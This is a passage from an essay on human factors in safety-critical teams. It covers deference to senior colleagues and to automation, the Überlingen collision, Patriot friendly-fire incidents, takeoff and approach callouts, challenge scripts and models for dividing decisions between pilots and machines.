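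P(correct | agreement) = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1)

= 0.72 / 0.74 ≈ 0.97

But if the consultant simply repeated the system's answer, her agreement adds nothing, and the probability that the answer is right is only 90%. A nurse who counts this as two opinions will think the chance of error is about 3% when it is actually 10%. The nurse often cannot tell whether the consultant reached her judgment independently and, because of anchoring, the consultant may not know either.

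Bienefeld and colleagues did not test this possibility, but they proposed studying a related question, whether a senior doctor trusts a junior more or less when the junior works with an AI system. A direct test could adapt the simulated operation in which a surgeon made a deliberate mistake in front of medical students. The surgeon would announce the same wrong step to every student, but would tell only half of them that a computer had recommended it. If fewer students objected in the half told about the computer, its recommendation would have made the surgeon harder to question.

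In the invented case of the ridge, the machine's warning contradicts the captain. This should make it easier for the first officer to speak up, because he can repeat the warning without claiming to know the airport better than she does. But he may assume that she heard it and has a good reason to ignore it, so repeating it will seem pointless to him.

### When pilots and autopilot work against each other

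*Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates* (Shively, Lachter and colleagues, 2018) extends crew resource management (CRM) to automation. One difficulty is that many automated systems give no reasons for what they do and may not even show how hard they are working, whereas a pilot can ask a human colleague to explain.

*Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) describes a Boeing 747 that was flying on autopilot near San Francisco in 1985 when its right outer engine failed. The aircraft began to swing to one side, and the autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing. The crew were concentrating on the falling airspeed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot to fly by hand, the correction ended, and the aircraft rolled to the right and dived. He regained control at 9,500 feet, after the aircraft had fallen about 32,000 feet. A human copilot who had to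 hold the controls hard over would probably have told the crew.

The pilot of an Airbus A300-600R and its autopilot worked against each other during an approach to Nagoya in 1994. The pilot accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing, so the autopilot began to raise the nose. He pushed the nose down to continue the descent but did not cancel the mode correctly. The autopilot treated his push as a disturbance and applied more force in the opposite direction. The aircraft eventually stalled and crashed.

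According to Inagaki, the pilot at Nagoya knew which mode was on. He also needed to know how to turn it off, so better awareness of the automation would not have been enough. Two pilots with conflicting aims might at least have discovered the conflict by talking.

### The collision at Überlingen

A crew can also receive conflicting instructions from an air traffic controller and a collision-avoidance system (TCAS), as happened over southern Germany on 1 July 2002. A Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev 154, with many schoolchildren on board, and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter were on crossing paths near Überlingen at about 36,000 feet. Both aircraft had TCAS.

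TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft and works out their position and height from the replies. When two aircraft with TCAS come too close, their systems coordinate their resolution advisories so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. According to Inagaki, the warning usually comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest. The pilots have to carry out the manoeuvre themselves.

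The controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled a warning function of his radar system and the main telephone lines, and he was occupied with a delayed aircraft on another frequency. He noticed the conflict late. About 43 seconds before the collision, he began telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. About seven seconds later, the Tupolev's crew received an advisory to climb and the Boeing's crew received one to descend.

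The Boeing's pilots followed their advisory. In the Tupolev, the captain was flying under the supervision of an instructor, who was in command. A copilot with no official duties on that flight sat behind them. According to the German investigators' account of the cockpit recording, the copilot pointed out that the system's instruction was to climb. The instructor answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked, "Descend?" The controller then repeated his instruction, and the Tupolev continued down. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

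The exchange resembles the one at Tenerife, where the captain gave one confident answer to a flight engineer's question. The copilot reported the advisory but did not say outright that the crew should follow it, and he had less authority than either of the people at the controls. His rank may have made him more hesitant, though the recording cannot show what he was thinking.

The instructor had reasons for his choice unrelated to his own rank. The controller was responsible for separating the aircraft and had spoken first, so the crew had already started to comply when the advisory came. To follow it, they would have had to reverse a decision in a few seconds. The Tupolev's flight manual also described controllers' instructions and looking outside as the most important protections against collision, and TCAS as an additional aid.

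The controller did not know about either advisory. TCAS did not display them on his screen, and the Tupolev's crew did not mention theirs. The Boeing's crew reported that they were descending, but he was dealing with the other aircraft and did not take it in. He also gave the Tupolev's crew the wrong position for the Boeing, so they looked for it on the wrong side.

Whether a crew's choice was safe depended on what the other crew did. The controller had told the Tupolev to descend but given the Boeing no new instruction. This left the following possible combinations.

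| Tupolev's crew follow | Boeing's crew follow | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The advisory | The advisory | The Tupolev climbs and the Boeing descends |
| The controller | The controller | The Tupolev descends and the Boeing stays level |
| The controller | The advisory | Both descend |
| The advisory | The controller | The Tupolev climbs and the Boeing stays level |

Three of the four combinations move the aircraft apart, some faster than others. In the combination that occurred, each crew obeyed a source it had reason to trust. Asking pilots to use their judgement cannot solve this problem. The crews needed a rule that both would follow, because neither could know in time what the other would decide.

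A similar conflict had already occurred in January 2001, when a Japan Airlines crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb. A second Japan Airlines aircraft was descending in response to its own advisory. The aircraft narrowly missed each other, and the violent manoeuvre injured about 100 people. The German investigators found that the rules and manuals on TCAS at the time of the Überlingen collision were incomplete and partly contradictory.

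In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, stated explicitly that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must not manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. They may depart from it only if following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew report an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the conflict is over. The rule for pilots is stricter than Inagaki's description, in which a pilot who is sure that an advisory is wrong may disregard it.

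Engineers also revised the TCAS software. The later version is better at reversing its advisories when one aircraft is not moving as expected, and it replaces an instruction to adjust vertical speed, which some pilots had misunderstood, with the spoken words "Level off."

The rule gives TCAS priority over the controller because the controller's radar picture is a few seconds old and he may be responsible for many aircraft, while the two TCAS units exchange information directly and select opposite manoeuvres. However, TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, the device that replies to it, and the controller may know about such an aircraft. The rule carries this risk, but it makes the two crews predictable to each other.

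Pilots do not always comply, even with a clear rule. Researchers who compared radar tracks with advisories have found pilots who responded late or too gently, and some who moved in the opposite direction. A pilot who can see another aircraft may judge that there is no danger, but she may be looking at the wrong aircraft. Even if she is right, the other crew's advisory is based on the assumption that she will follow hers.

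Delay also makes following an advisory less effective. Suppose an advisory comes 25 seconds before two aircraft are closest, and the pilot needs to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If she starts after five seconds, she has 20 seconds to climb and gains about 500 feet. If she first spends seven more seconds asking the controller, she gains only 325 feet. The actual gains would be somewhat smaller because the aircraft takes time to reach that climb rate.

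### Friendly aircraft and the Patriot system

At Überlingen, following the machine would have prevented the accident. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US crews operating the Patriot air-defence system followed a wrong classification and killed people on their own side. Patriot tracks objects in the air by radar, classifies them, and guides missiles against those it identifies as threats.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the operators believed they were the target. They checked for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft and received none.

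According to the British board of inquiry, the operators had about a minute to decide. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq might use. The operators' training had focused more on recognising threats than on false alarms. The identification equipment on the Tornado had probably failed.

Somebody outside the battery might have recognised the mistake, but some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived. The crew communicated with headquarters through another unit and could not see the fullest available picture of the air traffic. An operator who doubted the classification would have had to find other evidence, or persuade the rest of the crew without it, in the same minute.

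On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, reported in 2005 that the army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. Patriot worked largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, when people could not make each decision in time. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in this campaign, while Patriot units engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. Operators were far more likely to encounter friendly aircraft than the missiles their procedures had prepared them for.

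With so many friendly flights, even a very rare classification error matters. Suppose, using an invented error rate, that the system mistook one friendly mission in 10,000 for a missile and correctly identified all nine real missiles. Over the 41,000 missions, it would classify about 13 objects as missiles, and about four of them, or 31%, would be friendly aircraft.

The argument for obeying an unlikely ground-proximity warning does not apply to this decision, because a needless missile launch, unlike a needless climb, may kill an aircrew. Waiting was also dangerous, because a real missile could have killed the operators or the people they were protecting. The operators needed better evidence about the object but had little chance of getting it in a minute with poor communications.

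The British inquiry put more weight on the classification criteria, training and communications than on rank within the battery. But people with authority over the operators had chosen the criteria and the training long before the Tornado appeared. An operator who accepted the classification was trusting the machine's output and following his army training. To object, he would have had to doubt both the output and his training while believing a missile was coming towards him. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which it said would require changes to the software, displays and training.

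## Callouts, procedures and decisions made in advance

After the Überlingen collision, regulators stated explicitly which instruction pilots must follow, because two crews with seconds left cannot settle it between themselves. Airlines also settle many decisions within a single cockpit in advance. They set a limit, specify what the crew will do if the aircraft passes it, and assign one pilot to call out when that happens.

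### What a callout does

A callout is a short prescribed phrase that a crew member or a machine speaks at a set point or when the aircraft passes a limit. "Speed, twenty fast" is useful even when both pilots have a working airspeed display. Until somebody says it, the first officer may know that the aircraft is too fast without knowing whether the captain has noticed, and the captain may take the first officer's silence to mean that all is well. Afterwards both know it and each knows that the other knows, which philosophers and game theorists call common knowledge. The captain can no longer behave as if nobody had noticed the speed.

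A required callout also makes speaking up less risky. A first officer who volunteers a doubt seems to be judging his captain, but a required callout is part of his job, and he would have to explain himself if he kept quiet. The wording is fixed too, so he cannot soften it into a hint.

Callouts are most useful when the crew have already agreed how to respond to them. If "unstable" at 1,000 feet means they break off the landing, the pilots only have to decide whether the approach is unstable. The captain can still refuse, but she would be breaking a rule she accepted when nobody was in a hurry, which is harder than dismissing a junior's opinion.

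### A takeoff, call by call

Details differ between airlines, but a takeoff usually goes roughly like this:

1. Before the aircraft starts to roll, the captain reviews what the crew will stop for and who will do what.
2. At 80 or 100 knots, the pilot monitoring calls the speed from his own display, and the pilot flying must answer promptly.
3. Just before the aircraft reaches V1, the pilot monitoring says "V1". From then on the crew continue unless the aircraft cannot fly safely.
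4. At a slightly higher speed he calls "Rotate", and the pilot flying raises the nose.

The exchange at 80 or 100 knots has three purposes, according to SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff*, a page in an online safety reference. It marks the start of the high-speed part of the takeoff, confirms that the two airspeed displays agree, and shows that the pilot flying is conscious and paying attention.

The crew has far fewer reasons to stop after that call. A training presentation published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) includes system failures, burst tyres and unusual noises among the reasons to stop at low speed. At high speed, it lists only an engine failure, a fire, or an aircraft that is unsafe or unable to fly. Either pilot can usually call "Stop", although some airlines leave the actions that follow to the captain. Inagaki has modelled whether automation should sometimes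 make the decision instead.

### The V1 rule

US regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Abbreviations and symbols*, define V1 as the maximum speed at which the pilot must take the first action, such as braking, to stop the aircraft within the calculated distance. V1 is also the minimum speed at which the pilot can continue the takeoff after the most critical engine has failed and still reach the required height in the distance available.

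According to the Flight Safety Foundation, this two-part definition replaced the older phrase "takeoff decision speed". The old name is handy and still appears in training, but it can mislead. A pilot who starts deciding at V1 is already late, because the hand has to be moving by then. The pilot monitoring should therefore finish saying "V1" as the aircraft reaches that speed.

Even a short delay in rejecting a takeoff can send an aircraft off the end of the runway. Suppose V1 is 150 knots, the runway is just long enough to stop from that speed, and braking slows the aircraft by 3 metres per second every second. If the pilot starts braking two seconds late, while the aircraft is still gaining 4 knots a second, it uses up about 160 metres of runway and reaches 158 knots before braking begins. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so stopping also takes about 110 metres more.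 The aircraft therefore needs about 270 metres more runway than it has, and it leaves the end at nearly 80 knots.

Continuing a takeoff with a failed engine is frightening, but designers must show that the aircraft can climb away without it. There is no such guarantee that the aircraft can stop on the runway if the crew begins to stop after V1. *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (van Es, 2010) examined 135 accidents and serious incidents between 1980 and 2008 in which the crew did so. In 90% of them, the aircraft could not stop on the runway. The sample leaves out late stops that ended harmlessly and went unreported, so the true proportion of overruns is probably lower.

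Pilots get little practice at deciding whether to abandon a takeoff. Crews abandon about one takeoff in 1,800, and almost 90% of those stops begin below 100 knots. Van Es estimates that a long-haul pilot may abandon a takeoff once in 25 years.

Most modern aircraft also suppress many warnings during takeoff, typically from 80 knots until they reach 1,500 feet. A light for a minor fault at 140 knots could prompt a crew to attempt a stop far more dangerous than the fault. Any warning that does appear during that period therefore deserves to be taken seriously. As with the delayed fire bell described earlier, the drawback is that the crew cannot assume that no warning means no fault during that time.

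### An approach, call by call

An approach is stable when the aircraft is on the right path at the right speed and rate of descent, with its wheels and flaps set for landing and its engines at a suitable power. Airlines set heights, known as gates, by which all this must be true. They are typically 1,000 and 500 feet above the ground, according to Premium on Safety (2020), a safety newsletter. The calls run roughly as follows:

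1. Before descending, the crew agree on the route, the minimum altitude and what they will do if they have to break off.
2. At the gate, the pilot monitoring compares the aircraft with the list and calls "Stable" or "Unstable". If it is unstable at the last gate, the pilot flying must go around, which means adding power, climbing away and starting again.
3. Below the gate, the pilot monitoring calls any new departure from the limits, such as "Speed" or "Sink rate".
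4. At the minimum altitude for an approach in cloud, he calls "Minimums". The pilot flying answers "Landing" if she can see the runway or its lights, and "Go around" if she can't.

Either pilot can normally call a go-around until the crew deploy the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft after touchdown. In principle, a first officer who is only monitoring can therefore end an approach that the captain is flying.

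### What an observer saw on 60 flights

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) examines how closely crews follow such procedures. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the spare cockpit seat on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and noted every departure from the written procedures, however small. The crews had agreed to his presence, so they may have been more careful than usual.

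In Dismukes and Berman's study, an observer recorded 899 deviations, or 15 per flight on average. Of these, 194 involved checklists, 391 monitoring and 314 operating the aircraft. One airline's checklists alone had 197 items, each of which a pilot could get wrong in several ways, so Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews deviated on well under 1% of the opportunities.

Only 18% of the deviations were caught and corrected. Many hardly needed correcting, since a closer look at 31 of the flights found that 89% of the deviations had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. But about 9% left the aircraft in a state that the crew should not have allowed, such as flying at the wrong speed or with a system set incorrectly.

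Crews corrected only 12 of the 211 callouts that pilots omitted or made late. About two thirds of the 211 were "One thousand to go", which a pilot calls shortly before the aircraft levels off at a new altitude. Berman and a colleague estimated that crews missed this call around a third of the time, often because they waited for an automatic chime that sounds at the same point.

Monitoring captains caught 27.9% of the deviations made by the pilot flying, while monitoring first officers caught 12.1%. An authority gradient would produce this difference, but so would first officers noticing fewer deviations. An observer in the back seat cannot tell whether a pilot missed a deviation or decided not to mention it. Earlier simulator research cited by Dismukes and Berman found that pilots did both. Pilots most often said that they had seen the error and thought it too small to matter.

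### Why so few crews go around

Eleven of Berman's 60 approaches were unstable at some point. Two crews corrected the problem before the last gate. Nine approaches were still unstable at that gate, where one crew went around and eight continued to land. All eight became stable before touchdown, five of them by 500 feet. One became stable only at 200 feet and landed too far along the runway.

*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, Blajev and Curtis's 2017 report to Flight Safety Foundation, puts unstable approaches at 3.5% to 4% of all approaches, and go-arounds at only about 3% of the unstable ones. In 10,000 approaches, that would mean roughly 375 unstable ones and 11 go-arounds. The figures draw partly on a review from 2011, so they describe an older generation of cockpits and training. Berman's rate of one in nine is higher, but with so few cases the count could easily have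 been none or two.

Going around could prevent enough accidents to justify a great deal of effort, though perhaps not quite as many as Blajev and Curtis's report claims. Its headline figure is 54% of all accidents, which is 65%, the share that happen during approach and landing, multiplied by 83%. In the summary, however, 83% is the share of *runway excursions* that a go-around could have avoided, and excursions make up only about a third of accidents, which would reduce the figure to about 27%. Elsewhere the report cites an analysis in which going around could have prevented more than 80% of all approach and landing accidents, which would support the higher figure.

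The low rate is partly due to plan-continuation error, the tendency to carry on with a plan after conditions have changed. Pilots call it "press-on-itis". Investigators found it in 42% of 76 approach and landing accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997.

Continuing an unstable approach rarely feels like a decision. The aircraft is a little fast, the pilot flying reduces power, and the speed begins to fall. The landing always looks as if it might still work out, and nothing forces the pilot to choose again. Trying to rescue the approach also takes up most of the attention she needs to judge whether it can be rescued. Dismukes and Berman add that worries about fuel and punctuality can influence pilots without their noticing.

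Pilots cannot judge from their own experience how dangerous it is to continue an unstable approach. Suppose, with an invented accident rate, that one unstable approach in 50,000 ends in a crash if the crew continue. A short-haul pilot who makes 15,000 approaches in a career will see about 560 unstable ones. She has a 99% chance of retiring without an accident from any of them, and could reasonably conclude that they are harmless. An airline making a million approaches a year, with 37,500 of them unstable, would have three such crashes every four years. The limit therefore has to be set by somebody who can see the results of many pilots' approaches.

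A gate helps because pilots can tell at 1,000 feet whether a problem is fixed, whereas hope can sway their judgment of whether they can still fix it.

But many pilots think the gates are in the wrong place. Blajev and Curtis surveyed 2,340 pilots and found that they did not consider the criteria realistic. Pilots who had experienced both an unstable landing and a go-around were randomly assigned one to recall. This made them less likely to pick a flattering example, although those who recalled a go-around may remember being more alert than they were.

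The pilots have a point, because going around carries its own risks. Crews rarely perform the manoeuvre, which takes place close to the ground, and they report that one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. The 97% of crews who don't go around therefore aren't necessarily making the more dangerous choice. But when only 3% follow the written rule, a first officer who calls "Unstable, go around" may be asking his captain to do something that hardly anybody does. Blajev and Curtis proposed revised criteria, to be tried in service before anyone adopted them.

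### Scripts for challenging a superior

A callout gets the first fact into the open. Scripts for challenging tell the junior what to do if the senior ignores it.

Under the two-challenge rule, a person whose first challenge gets no adequate answer must challenge again. If that also fails, they must take stronger action. Airlines have long used a version of this rule to detect a pilot who has quietly collapsed at the controls. If the pilot flying does not respond properly to two calls, the other pilot assumes incapacitation and takes over. A junior doctor usually cannot take over an operation, so in a hospital the last step is more often to call another senior colleague.

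Robert Besco, a psychologist and retired airline captain, proposed PACE (probe, alert, challenge, emergency) in the 1990s for copilots who doubted what their captain was doing. In a hypothetical example, a captain is flying an approach thirty knots too fast as the aircraft nears its last gate.

| Step | What the first officer says | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | "Captain, are you happy with this speed?" | Finds out whether she has noticed |
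| Alert | "We're thirty knots fast, with the gate coming up." | States the problem |
| Challenge | "We're unstable. We need to go around." | States the action |
| Emergency | "Go around now, captain, or I'm taking control." | Sets a final limit |

She answers the probe with "It's coming back," and the alert with "I've got it." Both replies are reasonable, and if the speed were falling fast enough, the first officer could stop there. She does not answer the challenge. He gives the emergency warning, gets no response, says "I have control" and begins the climb.

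The script gives a hesitant junior an easy way to start. The opening question is close to the hints that first officers already prefer, and each step commits him to only a little more. But if each step takes two seconds to say and two more for a reply, the whole script takes 16 seconds, and the first officer above the ridge has ten. He would have to start near the end, with "Pull up, captain," and be ready to act.

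CUS is shorter and is common in hospitals. The letters stand for "concerned", "uncomfortable" and "safety". A nurse might say, "I'm concerned about her oxygen level," then, "I'm uncomfortable giving more sedative," and finally, "This is a safety issue. Please stop." The words work as a signal only if everybody has learned them. A surgeon who has never heard of CUS may take "uncomfortable" as a remark about the nurse's feelings.

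### Whether the training works

Pian-Smith et al. (2009), in *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule*, put 40 anaesthesia trainees through a simulated operation in which colleagues gave them reasons to object. An instructor then reviewed the case with them and taught them the rule, along with how to phrase a challenge by stating what they saw and what worried them, then asking for the other person's view. In a second simulated case, the trainees challenged the senior anaesthetist and the surgeon more often and phrased their challenges better, but they did not improve in the same way with the nurse.

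The result is encouraging because the improvement came where the difference in rank was greatest. But no comparison group did both cases without the lesson. Trainees who had just been through one simulation with many planted mistakes would probably be more willing to object in the next, even without the lesson.

A later trial did include a comparison group. Raemer and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, randomly assigned practising anaesthetists to do a simulated case either after a workshop on speaking up or without one. The workshop made no significant difference. The participants were qualified specialists rather than trainees, and may have had firmer habits. Together, the two studies suggest that a lesson can change what people say in a simulator soon afterwards, but not reliably.

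Neither study could show whether patients did better. The best-known evidence on outcomes is *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily and colleagues, 2010), which compared hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Annual surgical deaths fell by 18% in the 74 hospitals that had introduced team training and by 7% in the 34 that had not yet done so. The hospitals did not start the programme in random order, and it combined training staff to challenge one another with briefings, checklists and follow-up coaching. The study therefore supports the programme as a whole, but cannot show how much the challenging contributed or whether any particular script had an effect.

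Scripts also train only the speaker. In the simulated operation described earlier, encouragement from the surgeon led far more students to object, without their having to learn a script.

### When a machine makes the call

Machines now make many callouts, and the important difference is in what happens next.

| Callout | Who makes it | Who must respond | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eighty knots" | Pilot monitoring | Pilot flying, by answering | He calls again, then takes over |
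| "Unstable" at the last gate | Pilot monitoring | Pilot flying, by going around | He repeats it and may take over |
| Altitude chime | Machine | Usually nobody | The autopilot levels off, if the crew set it correctly |
| "V1" | Machine, on some aircraft | Usually nobody | The takeoff continues |
| "Terrain. Pull up." | Machine | Pilot flying, by climbing | The warning repeats |

A first officer who gets no answer from the captain learns something from the silence and can raise his voice, use her name or reach for the controls. The terrain warning in the invented case will sound the same the fifth time as the first, whether the captain has misheard it, fainted or decided it is false. Some aircraft can take over by themselves, but in most a person still has to act on the warning, and that falls to the first officer if the captain does nothing.

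An automated system has no career to risk by challenging a senior pilot, so it gives a chief pilot the same "Sink rate" call as a trainee. Blajev and Curtis recommend automatic alerts for unstable approaches as a priority, and think they could be the most effective single measure, since they leave less to the judgement of the pilot trying to rescue the landing. Automated systems also don't get distracted. On one of Berman's flights, a captain who was monitoring the takeoff became absorbed in a confusing power reading and forgot to call both "V1" and "Rotate". The first officer noticed about 10 knots late and called "Rotate" himself.

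A human callout can stop working as a check when an automatic alert duplicates it. The "one thousand to go" call is supposed to confirm independently that the aircraft is about to level off, but pilots who wait for the chime are only repeating it. If they have set the wrong altitude, or the automation isn't preparing to level off, the chime may not sound when it should, and a pilot who has learned to wait for it will also say nothing. Automated aids produced the same kind of omission error in the laboratory.

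An automatic "V1" callout has a similar weakness, because the crew usually calculate the speed and enter it themselves. If the speed is wrong, the system still announces "V1" when the aircraft reaches it, in the same voice as a correct callout. Designers have responded with further checks. Airbus describes a series of these, beginning with a test button on the A300 and A310 that checks whether the aircraft is correctly set up for takeoff, and presents them as a backup to the crew's own cross-checks.

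### When the rule does not fit

Teams can't decide everything in advance because nobody can foresee every situation. On US Airways flight 1549, which landed on the Hudson River, the crew used an engine-failure checklist written for an aircraft at cruising height, with far more time. They got through only about a third of it before landing. The captain had already started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity, without waiting to reach that step.

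A less famous example shows how little a pilot can think through in the last second before V1. A captain named Runik told AIN (2015), a trade publication, about a Boeing 747 takeoff in Tokyo. Just before V1, a red warning indicated that the flaps were wrongly set, but he continued the takeoff. His crew criticised him for it, and he began to doubt himself, since without flaps the aircraft would have been about 100 knots too slow to manoeuvre safely. He worked out why he had probably been right only after the aircraft had climbed above 10,000 feet. If the flaps had been wrong, the warning would have sounded as soon as he applied takeoff power.

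His reasoning was good, but several minutes too late. The best reply to the objection is that someone can do such reasoning on the ground and say in the briefing that a configuration warning appearing only at high speed is probably false. That makes the procedure longer and a little more complicated, but the crew don't have to work this out at 150 knots.

Leaving room for judgement is hard. The V1 rule needs its exception for an aircraft that is unsafe to fly. Flight Safety Foundation describes a Boeing 737 first officer who abandoned a takeoff after V1 because he believed the aircraft would not fly safely. The captain took over, as the airline's procedure required, and stopped with 500 metres of a 3,000-metre runway left. Nobody was hurt, and the Dutch investigators neither faulted nor condoned the decision.

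Other crews have used the exception and been wrong. At Frankfurt in 1993, the captain of a Boeing 747 saw two buzzards over the runway, heard a bang and believed that he had lost two engines. He began to stop at 177 knots, above V1, and had to steer onto soft ground. One bird had gone into one engine. Van Es judged that 51% of the late stops before 1994 should not have happened, compared with 44% between 1994 and 2008, when a new industry training package was in use. He adds that this is hindsight and that most of the pilots thought they were right. Training gives pilots few examples of what "unsafe to fly" feels like, so they have to judge by vibration and noise.

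The same problem arises at the approach gates. Dismukes and Berman describe an aircraft that passes the gate with everything correct except that the engines have not yet reached the required power, though the pilot is already moving the levers. Calling a go-around there seems pedantic. If the airline allows discretion, some crews will use it much closer to the ground. If it forbids discretion but quietly expects pilots to land on time, they will conclude that the rule is not meant to be followed and may start to treat other rules the same way. Dismukes and Berman would accept either a strict limit or a stated tolerance, as long as the airline really expects crews to follow it.

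Another complaint about procedures is that people recite them without paying attention. In August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus with its cabin-pressure control set to manual. The crew missed this while preparing the cockpit, on the checklist before engine start and on the checklist after takeoff. They apparently mistook the pressure warning for one about takeoff settings. They kept climbing and lost consciousness, and all 121 people on board died.

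Three checks by the same two people are not independent. A pilot who has seen a switch in the right position a thousand times may look straight at it and see what he expects, or may answer from memory of an earlier flight. Adding a fourth check would probably have helped less than changing how the crew did the first three. Berman watched one first officer point at every switch as he named it. Dismukes and Berman also suggest callouts that include a number, such as "twenty knots fast." A pilot has to read the speed to say that, but he can say "Checked" without looking.

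Both remedies slow the crew down, and airlines that ask pilots to be deliberate also ask them to leave on time.

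## Who should have the final say when seconds remain

Somebody still has to carry out a procedure. If that person may be too slow, designers can let the machine act by itself, but they must then decide whether the crew may stop it. In the invented case, an aircraft that climbed automatically would have cleared the ridge whatever the captain said, but it would also have climbed on two of her earlier approaches, when the warning was false.

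### Comparing a person's errors with a machine's

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed a test for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect a failure. The test uses the probability of a failure, the rates at which the person and the machine miss failures and raise false alarms, and the benefit or harm from right and wrong decisions. The designer calculates the average result for the person and for the machine, then gives the job to whichever does better.

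If right decisions cost nothing, the average loss per check is:

Average loss = p × m × M + (1 − p) × f × F

Here p is the probability of a failure, m is the miss rate, M is the harm from a miss, f is the false-alarm rate and F is the harm from a false alarm. Only m and f differ between the person and the machine.

Suppose one check in 1,000 involves a failure. A person misses 10% of failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal cases, while a machine misses 1% and raises a false alarm in 5%. Over a million checks, the machine catches 90 more failures than the person but raises 39,960 more false alarms, or 444 for each extra failure caught. The machine is the better choice only if a miss does more than 444 times as much harm as a false alarm. A plane crash does far more harm than 444 needless climbs, but a needless shutdown of a power station is expensive, so the person might be the better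 choice there.

The test is useful because people using it have to say what they disagree about. Someone who thinks a pilot's judgement is better than a machine's has to say whether pilots miss fewer failures, raise fewer false alarms, or both, and others can then check that claim.

The figures may be hard to get, especially for failures that almost never happen. They can also change once the machine has the job, because a pilot who no longer expects to act may miss more failures. But the most important omission is time. A pilot who recognises a failed engine but brakes two seconds too late has not missed the failure, but the aircraft still runs off the runway. A designer could count late responses as misses, but the miss rate would then depend on when the alert came. The same pilot might respond in time to nearly every alert at 100 knots and to none just before V1. The designer would have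 to repeat the test for each moment of the takeoff, and the answer could change from one moment to the next.

### An engine alert during takeoff

Inagaki built a model for a crew who receive an engine-failure alert on the runway. He writes that pilots have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, work out what it means, decide and begin to stop. *Situation-Adaptive Autonomy* (Inagaki, 1999) cites statistics showing that crews could have avoided 80% of accidents and incidents involving aborted takeoffs by continuing the takeoff or by stopping correctly.

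The model makes these assumptions:

- The alert may be false.
- The pilot may misjudge it, taking a true alert for a false one or the reverse.
- The pilot may hesitate, unable to say which it is. A hesitating pilot either trusts the alert and assumes that the engine has failed, or distrusts it and assumes that the engine is working.
- The pilot needs time to respond.
- Different mistakes have different costs. A crew who wrongly take off may have to dump fuel and make an emergency landing, a crew who stop needlessly lose a takeoff, and a crew who stop too late may run off the runway.

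Inagaki compared the average loss when the machine decides with the average loss when the pilot decides. The table gives the result for four possible alert times.

| When the alert comes | Who can still begin to stop by V1 | Who has the lower average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | The pilot and the machine | The pilot |
| Near V1 | The machine, and a pilot who doesn't hesitate | It depends on the circumstances |
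| Almost at V1 | Only the machine | It depends on the circumstances |
| Even closer to V1 | Nobody | The machine |

The pilot presumably does better at low speed because there is time to recognise a false alert. Inagaki concluded in 2000 that designers should let authority pass between the pilot and the automation as the situation changes, rather than always giving the decision to one of them.

At the last of the four moments, the machine only continues the takeoff, so this conclusion is narrower than "machines should decide in emergencies". Inagaki thought no pilot would accept a machine that braked while the pilot was trying to take off. The machine's advantage comes from one likely mistake, in which the pilot knows the engine failed before V1 and so tries to stop, although the aircraft will have passed V1 by the time the brakes come on.

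Designers may be able to prevent that mistake without taking authority from the pilot. The pilot has to interpret "Engine failure" because it means stop if it appears before V1 and go if it appears after. If the display showed "Go" instead, the pilot in the model would do as well as the machine at the last moment. The machine would still have an advantage slightly earlier, when only it is fast enough to stop.

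The conclusion also depends on the machine having the right V1. If the crew entered the wrong speed, the machine would take over at the wrong time. The model covers only engine alerts, although Inagaki acknowledges that a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. The V1 rule has an exception for an aircraft that cannot fly safely, and a machine that always continued the takeoff after V1 would remove it. A machine that prevented every late stop would have prevented the roughly half that van Es judged mistaken, but also any that saved the aircraft.

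Jamieson and Skraaning, who have studied automation for twenty years, report that human-factors models have been of little use in predicting how well people perform in realistic simulators. They were writing about complex process control, and Inagaki's model is simpler than most, but its result still needs testing with people.

### The same choice with invented figures

A simpler example, with invented figures, shows how a small risk of delay can outweigh better judgement. Suppose an engine alert sounds shortly before V1, and such alerts are correct 80% of the time. A needless abort does 10 units of harm, as does failing to abort when necessary. An abort that begins too late does 50. The machine aborts after every alert and always begins in time, so it is wrong only when the alert is false, and the average harm is 0.2 × 10 = 2 units per alert.

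The pilot misjudges 10% of alerts, which costs her an average of 0.1 × 10 = 1. She correctly decides to abort in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases. If s is the share of those aborts that she begins late, they cost her a further 0.72 × 50 × s:

Pilot's average loss = 1 + 36s

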